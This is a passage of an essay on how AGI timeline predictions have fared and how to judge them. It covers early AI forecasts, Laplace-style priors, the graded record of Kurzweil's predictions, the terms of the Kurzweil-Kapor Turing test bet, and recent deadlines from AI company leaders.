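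There are good reasons to doubt Darrach. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with him, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

If the quotation is genuine, the prediction had failed by the end of 1978, but if Darrach invented it, there is nothing to grade. Minsky was an optimist either way. In 1967 he had written that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That statement is undisputed and is a better example of early overconfidence, though a judge would still have to decide how long a generation is and what "substantially" means.

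The mathematician I. J. Good was more precise, and he revised his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

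Muehlhauser read histories of the field and traced many predictions to their original sources to check whether such optimism was typical. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and was real among some of the founders, but that the famous quotations often exaggerate it. Most early AI publications did not mention how fast the field would progress. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

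The earliest known survey dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. Nearly three quarters therefore avoided the field's well-known mistake of predicting human-level AI too soon. The survey apparently included no question about confidence, so we can't tell whether the early group thought their date was certain or only somewhat more likely than not.

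Muehlhauser thinks he could easily have believed Simon and Minsky at the time if he had done less than 15 hours of reading, mostly guided by them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He already knew what had happened since, so he may be overestimating his own judgment.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the largest early attempt to study such predictions systematically. It drew on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

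Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median of a group of experts' estimates. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. For phrases like "during this century", he had to judge whether the writer meant a range or a deadline.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the dates to be poor. Experts tend to predict well when they get quick feedback, but someone who predicts AGI in 25 years has to wait that long for any. AGI might also depend on new ideas, which are harder to schedule than routine engineering. As a comparison, they noted that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

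The dates were widely scattered. Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100. But 34 of the 95, or 36 percent, named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. A cynical explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but late enough that nobody will check the prediction during the researcher's career. The data did not support the rival theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

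The paper also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. The paper had apparently used a column for how each person reached their prediction, which had "expert authority" as one possible entry. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and at least three others counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

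Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the predictor's field, and Grace published his figures. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasts, had already edited the same data and calculated a median date for each group's predictions made since 2000. These medians differ a great deal between groups.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead (Armstrong) | Over 75 years ahead (Armstrong) | Median date, since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
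|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The samples are small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others in the last column. The differences between groups still rule out the claim that expertise had no effect on the dates people gave, but they can't show which group was right.

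AI Impacts also dated the predictions differently from Armstrong, using the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. Armstrong might treat "within about 100 years" as a range and take its midpoint, so his estimate could be 50 years earlier than for "in about 100 years." The median date became 2037, compared with 2030 in the original analysis.

The re-analysis partly supports the story of early hype. The six earliest predictions all put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median, which would happen by chance only 1.6 percent of the time ($0.5^6$). Later predictions tended to put AI about equally far ahead, whatever year they were made. This fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away, but it is weak evidence for the joke because most of the predictions date from within 20 years of one another. Only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012.

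The predictors were also not independent. Muehlhauser sorted a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search through other social networks might have found quite different dates.

### Why a list of misses is weak evidence

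People often cite this history as a base rate, the share of similar past predictions that came true. They argue that every prediction of AGI whose date has passed has failed, so the next one probably will too.

Until an event happens, every expired prediction of it is a miss. All the expired predictions of AGI would have failed by now whether it arrives next year or in 2300. On May 10, 1997, every expired prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match was wrong, and a computer did it the next day. The misses do show that Simon and Good were overconfident, which is a reason to put less trust in an unsupported date from another enthusiast. But once we know that AGI hasn't arrived, the failure of the expired predictions adds almost nothing to what we know about when it will.

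Some collections make the record look worse because they include only failed predictions. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list from August 2026, contains 44 statements by 30 people and was limited to statements whose deadlines had passed unmet. Its 100 percent failure rate is therefore a result of how the statements were selected. The list includes the chess master David Levy for later bets that he lost, although he had won his original bet that no computer would beat him by 1978. A list of this kind also excludes Kasparov's "never", a famous mistake about AI, because it had no deadline.

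Even a collector without such a rule will find too many early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect AGI in ten years have something urgent and surprising to say, so they may be more likely to write about it than people who expect it in 150 years. Suppose also that ten authors write books about life in 2050, and each expects AGI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, adding their predictions to the record, while the others may leave it out.

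People who collect predictions sometimes add to the problem. The original database included a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but it listed only Kurzweil's prediction that one would and left out his opponent's prediction that none would. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys, which also include people who have nothing exciting to say. The median dates from surveys were later by very roughly a decade or a little less.

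Career choice may matter more. People who think AGI is within reach are more likely to work on it, so the field partly selects for optimists. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* notes that AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Some of that gap could reflect real knowledge, so two decades is probably an upper limit on this bias.

### What 70 years without AGI implies

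The absence of AGI after decades of research is still evidence, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning such evidence into a probability. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on every day so far. For AGI, suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and that at the start every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $N$ years without success, the chance for the next year is

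$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^N\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp} = \frac{1}{N+2}$$

AI research is usually said to have begun at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so $N$ is now about 70 and the chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. Each further failure lowers the chance for the year after it. The probability of ten more failures in a row is

$$\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81} = \frac{71}{81} \approx 0.88$$

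That leaves about a 12 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Believers in imminent AGI will find this low, but it is far higher than the zero one might naively infer from the record.

The rule gives implausibly high odds when a field is new. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, a more extreme forecast than any Simon made. The result also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each day is an attempt, the chance of success in the first year becomes 365/366, or 99.7 percent. After 70 years the choice matters much less, and switching from yearly to daily attempts would raise the current ten-year figure only from 12.3 to 12.5 percent.

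Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50 percent with an estimate based on other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and on inventions that had transformed work and society. He judged that the chance of AGI in the first year should have been between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. In his preferred version, the chance of AGI in the next year after $n$ failed years is $1/(300+n)$. In 2021 this gave a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule. After 70 failed years, the same formula gives 2.6 percent for the next ten years.

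Under the formula, seventy years of failure reduce the annual chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a drop of about a fifth. Nearly all of the pessimism in a low final estimate therefore comes from the starting assumption. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting attempts, because a year of AI research now involves far more people and computing power than a year in the 1960s. Davidson therefore also counted each 1 percent increase in the total amount of research done as an attempt, which raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. Counting increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system raised it to 15 percent. He combined the three methods using weights he acknowledged were intuitive, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible,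 and arrived at 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

### When to look at the machines instead

Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people to update with other evidence. His method uses how much effort has been made so far and the fact that nobody has succeeded, but leaves out how close anyone has come. That is reasonable only when nobody can tell how close they are.

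In 1989, for example, 32 years had passed since Simon's talk without a computer that could beat the world chess champion, so Laplace's rule gave about a 20 percent chance of one in the next eight years. But computers had just beaten two top grandmasters, Lajos Portisch and Bent Larsen. Programs also had ratings, which showed how far they were behind the champion and how fast they were catching up. A forecaster with those ratings had good reason to go well above 20 percent. Kasparov knew about the two defeats but still predicted that a computer would never beat the world champion.

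AGI has no rating scale like the one for chess, and its definition covers many more abilities. In 2022 Epoch AI noted that Davidson's method gave near-term chances that were too high, because the AI systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. AI agents now finish day-long software tasks, so by the same reasoning the method's near-term chances are probably too low if AGI is defined by work done at a screen. An annual chance derived mostly from years when programs could do no such tasks is a bad guide to the next few years. If the definition includes physical work, there is less direct evidence and the historical figures deserve more weight.

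To move from Laplace's 12 percent to an even chance of AGI within ten years, a forecaster needs evidence about seven times as likely to appear if AGI is that close as if it isn't. A forecaster who starts from the 2.6 percent that Davidson's central figure implies needs evidence about 37 times as likely.

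## Kurzweil's lists and the bet on the Turing test

Ray Kurzweil thinks he has strong evidence for predicting what computers will do and when. He argues that the computing power a dollar buys has followed a smooth curve since the US census of 1890, through two world wars and the Great Depression, and he extends such curves into the future. His best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

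Kurzweil also points to his record. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. One success proves little, but his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains more than a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019, and several people have graded them.

### Five sets of grades

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009. He called 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent he reported as correct. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a couple of years, and he thought these should count because he had made his predictions for whole decades.

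Stuart Armstrong, who had analyzed the 95 dates for human-level AI with Kaj Sotala, recruited outside judges for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Of their 531 ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group, from a volunteering website called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent of ratings true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

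Armstrong published his instructions in a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. Graders could count anything that came true by the end of 2011, but they were not to give an ambiguous sentence the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. "Two mighty towers will fall" would fail this test, because nobody could have used it to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001. Obvious predictions got full credit. The two extra years cover much of what Kurzweil called essentially correct, so lateness explains little of the gap between his score and the graders'.

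In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements about 2019, and the results were much worse for Kurzweil. About 24 percent of the ratings were on the true side and 65 percent on the false side. The graders were unanimous on five statements and called all five false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn at the eyes. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

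Dan Luu graded 59 predictions from the Wikipedia list, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and found that four, or 7 percent, were right. Many of the 59 were for 2019, so the gap between 86 and 7 percent exaggerates how differently people judged the same predictions.

| Graders | Predictions for | Number graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
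| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

"Right" here includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false". The figures for the three volunteer groups are shares of ratings, while those for Kurzweil and Luu are shares of predictions.

The two groups of graders in 2013 differed by 12 percentage points on the same statements, which shows roughly how much the result depends on who does the grading. Most statements got only one rating on Youtopia, so one person's judgment often decided the result. But even the more lenient group gave Kurzweil less than half the score he gave himself.

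### One sentence, several verdicts

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was that "cables are disappearing." He marked it correct and pointed out that he had not said they would be gone. Armstrong, who tried out ten random predictions before recruiting anyone, called it weakly true because wireless devices had spread, though his own office was full of cables. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even in 2022. They disagreed mainly about whether "disappearing" means that cables are becoming less common or that they are nearly gone. Kurzweil used the first meaning, under which the prediction could hardly have failed.

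Kurzweil also predicted that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. He marked this correct too, citing a US Army brigade and a few consumer products. Luu objected that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. If a small number of military users is enough, the prediction was already true when it was published.

Kurzweil's prediction about dictation was more precise. He expected speech recognition software to produce "the majority of text". He admitted that it did not, but rated the prediction "partially correct" because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. Armstrong called the prediction false. A majority is a threshold, and the partial grade let Kurzweil take credit for progress toward it even though it had not been reached.

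For some of his evidence, Kurzweil stretched the meaning of ordinary words. To show that people commonly wore computers embedded in their clothing, he cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. To get close to "at least a dozen computers" on and around a typical person, he counted each processor core as a computer. At a conference in 2005, he said that "by 2010 computers will disappear". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* mocks the defense that this was technically correct because he meant computers would be embedded in other things.

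Kurzweil fairly complained that one critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored the rest of the 147, so the list was weak evidence of his overall record. A reader of Armstrong's results also wondered whether the volunteers didn't know that some of the products existed. Showing them Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again would test that.

Even the number of predictions depends on how the grader divides the text. Two of Armstrong's 172 statements were "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional". One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two on a failed prediction about smart roads. A grader who kept the sentences together could have given him zero out of one.

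The method of combining the ratings also affects the result. Luu thought pooling them all was meaningless because volunteers had skipped statements as they liked, so he preferred to average the ratings for each statement. For 2019, only three of the 105 averages round to "true" and only 32 to "false". The other 70 fall in between, because a few dissenters can pull an average away from the end of the scale. Pooling the ratings gives 24 percent right and 65 percent wrong, while averaging them by statement gives 3 percent right and 30 percent wrong.

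The least confusing prediction included a number. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. In 2010, IBM was building a machine that fast, due to start running in 2012. Kurzweil called his prediction "off by a few years" and a critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong", but both could see how late the machine was.

### Whether 42 percent is a good score

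Armstrong thought that even 30 percent would be much better than chance, because so many of the predictions were specific. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh took much the same view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

It is hard to say what score chance alone would produce, though. Readers suggested comparisons that would help. One remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions he believed. If he found his copy, he could compare his guesses with Kurzweil's predictions. Another proposed giving a separate group of graders the negation of each sentence, such as "cables are not disappearing". If 60 percent of graders accepted the original and 60 percent of the other group accepted the negation, that would show graders were too willing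 to agree with what they read.

Luu objected that the successes tended to be dull. One of the four was that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants and other aids, and the number of implants was already growing slowly when Kurzweil wrote. A forecaster can raise a total score by adding safe predictions, so a good record on those is no reason to believe a bold one like human-level AI by 2029.

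Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions may just have been too early. One reader noted in 2020 that several of his software predictions for 2019, such as people using translation apps in ordinary conversation, had come true within the previous few years. His hardware predictions did worse, and there was no sign of chips made of carbon nanotubes. Armstrong pointed out that many of the predictions would stay true once they came true, so the score should rise the longer graders wait. A higher score later would support Kurzweil's picture of the future but not his dates. The dates matter a great deal by his own account, since he is an inventor who took up forecasting because most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late.

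### The rules of the $20,000 bet

Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test has far better rules than his lists. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the test by 2029. The money and the interest will go to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, which was the first on its Long Bets website.

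When Alan Turing described the test in 1950, he left open how long the questioning should last and how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil and Kapor settled both in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Each names one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may all invent their life stories.

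Afterwards each judge labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the foils.

The second condition is harder than it looks. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from the people at all, so that each of them ranks the four at random and labels the lowest one as the machine. The computer meets the first condition with a probability of

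$$3\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)+\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{27}{32} \approx 0.84$$

To meet the second condition, the computer has to finish in the top half of the four. Without ties, the chance would be 50 percent. Ties count in the computer's favor and raise the chance to 9/16, or 56 percent, across all the possible rankings. In this model, a computer that meets the second condition always meets the first, so a perfect imitator would pass a single trial only 56 percent of the time.

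The published rules do not specify how many trials in a session the computer must pass. If three trials are independent, the perfect imitator has a 92 percent chance of passing at least one, a 59 percent chance of passing at least two and an 18 percent chance of passing all three. The committee writes the detailed procedures, so it could nearly decide the bet before the session begins by choosing this number. Each side has one member on the committee, so the third member's view may be decisive.

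Another clause has become harder to apply. It bars judges and foils whose intelligence has been enhanced with machine intelligence, including by "the use of an external computer". In 2002 that excluded almost no one. Now that more than a billion people use AI, the committee will have to decide whether the clause disqualifies a foil who uses a chatbot at work, or only one who uses it during the interview.

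The timetable favors Kurzweil. He can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it, although the foundation does not have to run more than two sessions before the final one. Each session gives him another chance to win, while Kapor wins only if no machine passes by the end of 2029.

Even a clear result may not end the argument. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but says his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because he takes Kapor to mean that a pass is centuries away, if it ever happens. Kurzweil made the same allowance when he graded his predictions for 2009, but it won't affect the result of the bet, because the two men wrote down the deadline.

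### Why short chats don't settle it

People have announced several times that a computer passed the Turing test, including in 2014, when the computer was a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript and did not regard the bet as won, even though a pass would have been in his favor. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

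In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much stronger result. Their judges chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a certain kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

This makes a win for Kurzweil more likely, but it doesn't decide the bet. An interview under the bet's rules lasts two hours, 24 times as long, so a judge can return to an earlier story and look for contradictions, or teach the candidate a new game and see how it learns. Jones and Bergen used students and paid online participants as judges, whereas the committee can choose people who know how to recognize a language model. A judge might recognize a capable model by what it does too well, so the model would have to type at human speed and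 hide most of its knowledge. Today's best models might still pass, but only a session under the agreed rules can show that.

The bet was still open in October 2025. Barnett (2020) had put it to forecasters on Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 of them together gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. Another Metaculus question (2022) asks when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The median forecast was May 10, 2029, with a quarter of the probability before November 9, 2026 and a quarter after October 2033. That distribution implies perhaps a 55 to 60 percent chance of a pass before 2030, well below 85 percent.

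The two questions sound alike, and the difference between their answers probably has more to do with the rules and who answered than with AI. One plausible reason is that the bet guarantees a final session in 2029, while a test nobody has promised to hold might come years after a machine could pass it. Researchers have less and less reason to hold one. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a research center at the University of Cambridge, describes the test as largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago. A session needs at least 72 hours of interviews, and someone has to pay for it. Even if a machine could pass in 2026, the public verdict might not come until 2029.

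### Metaculus's bundles of tests

Metaculus has two widely quoted questions about AGI, one on when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI and the other on the first "general" AI. Each includes a Turing test among the four tasks in its column, and a single system has to do all four.

| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound |
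| Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car |

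A bundle of requirements prevents success by a system that is brilliant at one thing and useless at others. But the date depends on the last requirement to be met, and here that could be a formality. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, has not been held since 2019, so someone now has to judge whether a system would have won it.

The SAT condition is worse, because developers train language models on a large part of the public web, which contains far more than ten SAT exams. On a strict reading, this training data disqualifies even a model that answers every question correctly, and no company is likely to train a new model without the exams to meet a forecasting website's condition. The condition made sense as a way to rule out memorization, but it now depends on how many SAT exams are in the training data, which developers have little reason to control.

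Metaculus also accepts a credible statement from the developers that their system could do everything on the list. This removes some of the delay, but companies have little to gain from certifying abilities such as finishing a 1984 video game. If an AI has all four abilities, and there is an independent 70 percent chance for each that somebody has published convincing evidence, the chance of evidence for all four is $0.7^4$, or 24 percent. To answer such a question well, forecasters have to predict both the technology and the publication of evidence, and a reader who sees only the median date can't separate the two.

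The delay can also distort other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many years will pass between an AI passing the "silver" Turing test and the development of AGI. In October 2025 the median forecast was 1.33 years. If the judges recognize the silver pass a year late, that gap will look a year shorter even though AI developed at the same speed.

A system could also meet every condition in a bundle before some people would call it AGI. The weaker list includes no physical work or jobs that last for weeks, and the only physical task on the stronger list is building the model car. A robot could do that without being able to repair a sink. Metaculus's question about factoring an RSA number avoids both problems because it resolves on a single public result, and anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

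## Company leaders' deadlines: 90 percent of code and the AI research intern

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor runs for 27 years. Leaders of AI companies now name deadlines only months away, which should make their predictions easier to judge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one of the shortest in a public interview on March 10, 2025. Asked whether AI would let people do more or leave everyone on the sofa collecting a basic income, he used programming as his example. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it.

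The first deadline therefore fell between June 10 and September 10, 2025, and the second on March 10, 2026. The first prediction was worded as a forecast, though without a probability ("I think we'll be there"), and the second only as a possibility ("we may be").

Amodei had been more careful a few minutes earlier. He said that in two, three or maybe four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". Judges can score that prediction in 2029 if they can agree on what counts as matching a Nobel laureate.

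He also said programmers would still decide what to build, make the main design decisions, fit new code to old and notice insecure designs. He expected them to become more productive until AI took over those tasks too. So the fact that companies still employ programmers doesn't refute the forecast.

### Whose code

Keenable grades the forecast as missed because the most generous public figures for large technology companies were 25 to 30 percent. It calls the metric ambiguous in the same entry, and adds in its longer list that the share can vary by organization.

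The best-known figures of that size predate the deadline. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025, Satya Nadella put Microsoft's share at 20 to 30 percent. In an independent study, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognize AI-written code on the website GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote about 30 percent of the Python functions from US programmers at the end of 2024.

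None of these figures describes September 2025, but they show how far the industry had to go. At 30 percent, AI writes three lines of code for every seven that people write, and at 90 percent it writes nine for every one. Going from 30 to 90 percent therefore requires AI's output to grow 21-fold relative to people's, although its share only triples. An increase of that size across the whole industry, in well under a year, would have been hard to miss.

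In October 2025, Amodei said at the annual conference of Salesforce, a software company, that his prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. According to a later report by Hvylya, a news site, Anthropic disclosed that AI writes up to 90 percent of its training code. That figure is a maximum, and training code is only part of the code the company writes.

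Amodei defended the forecast by narrowing its scope after the deadline. His original words give the narrow reading some support, since he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", and "we" could mean Anthropic. But he was answering a question about jobs in general, and he said "the code", not "our code", so most listeners would have thought he meant programming as a whole. On that reading the forecast was wrong, and Anthropic's success hardly changes the total. For example, if the leading AI laboratories wrote 1 percent of the world's code, and AI wrote 90 percent of that and 30 percent of the rest, AI's overall share would be 30.6 percent.

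### What counts as writing it

Even for a single company, the percentage depends on what is counted. In a hypothetical team, AI drafts 1,800 lines of code in a week and programmers write 200 by hand. Reviewers throw out half of the AI's lines. All the remaining code goes into the team's product as 100 changes. The AI wrote 50 of them alone, the programmers wrote 20 alone, and they wrote the other 30 together.

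| What the team counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Lines drafted | 90% |
| Lines that reach the product | 82% |
| Accepted changes with any AI-written lines | 80% |
| Accepted changes written by AI alone | 50% |

Only the first count meets the forecast. Pichai's figure is closest to the second, because it covers code that engineers had accepted. A company that wanted a high number could also include every line that a programmer started and an autocomplete tool finished.

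AI's share of code is a poor measure of its effect on jobs, which the question had been about. If a programmer writes as much as last year and AI adds nine times as many lines, AI's share is 90 percent and the programmer has lost no work. Amodei later called the share of lines a very weak criterion. He would have been fairer to listeners if he had said so in March 2025, when the number was making headlines.

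### Altman's intern: goal, possibility or prediction

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave dates for two goals on a livestream. Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In a written summary, he called these internal goals and warned, "We may totally fail at this goal."

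Neither wording is a forecast, but a reporter for The Information understood OpenAI to have made a "very specific prediction" that it would have such systems. By the time OpenAI announced success, it was apparently calling the goal a prediction too. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Altman telling 2,500 developers on September 29, 2026 that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months.

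This arrangement carried little risk for OpenAI. If the intern hadn't arrived, Altman could have pointed to his warning, and few people would have called him a bad forecaster for missing a goal. Once OpenAI judged that it had arrived, the goal could be presented as a correct prediction. To deserve credit as a forecaster, Altman would have had to risk being wrong by giving a probability in October 2025.

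Keenable makes the reverse mistake and counts a missed goal as a failed prediction. Its list includes Salesforce head Marc Benioff's target of one billion AI agents by the end of 2025, which Salesforce missed by a wide margin.

### How OpenAI defined the intern

Nobody outside OpenAI could have graded the goal in October 2025, because "intern-level" had no public test. Descriptions of the term came later or from individual employees. Lukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, thought it meant that a researcher could hand the system a fairly clear idea and say "please just implement it". In March 2026 Pachocki described something "you can delegate tasks to that would take a person a few days", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

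OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as software that "can carry out" well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for "a few days". Pachocki had not said in March that the tasks would be well defined or that a person would direct the work. Those conditions make the goal easier to reach, but Kaiser's version was about as modest, so it isn't clear that OpenAI lowered its standard. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that completes one such task in ten could meet it.

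Most of the published evidence concerned how much researchers used the system. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Across the research organization, AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work.

OpenAI based that last figure on running time, so an agent that works all night and produces nothing useful adds to the total. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead described it as three days of "research output" per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly explained that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these measures suggest. For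 example, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025.

The success rates are more informative. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. On stage with Altman, the OpenAI research lead Tejal Patwardhan said that the models now finished more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. In November the company published more detail, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes:

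| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These tasks are all shorter than the "few days" in the definition. If a three-day task were three independent days of work, each with a 35 percent chance of going well, an agent would finish it alone about 4 percent of the time ($0.35^3$). The real figure is probably higher, since an agent that gets through the first day has shown that the task suits it. The definition also allows human direction, so an intern that often needs help can still qualify.

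### How outsiders judged it

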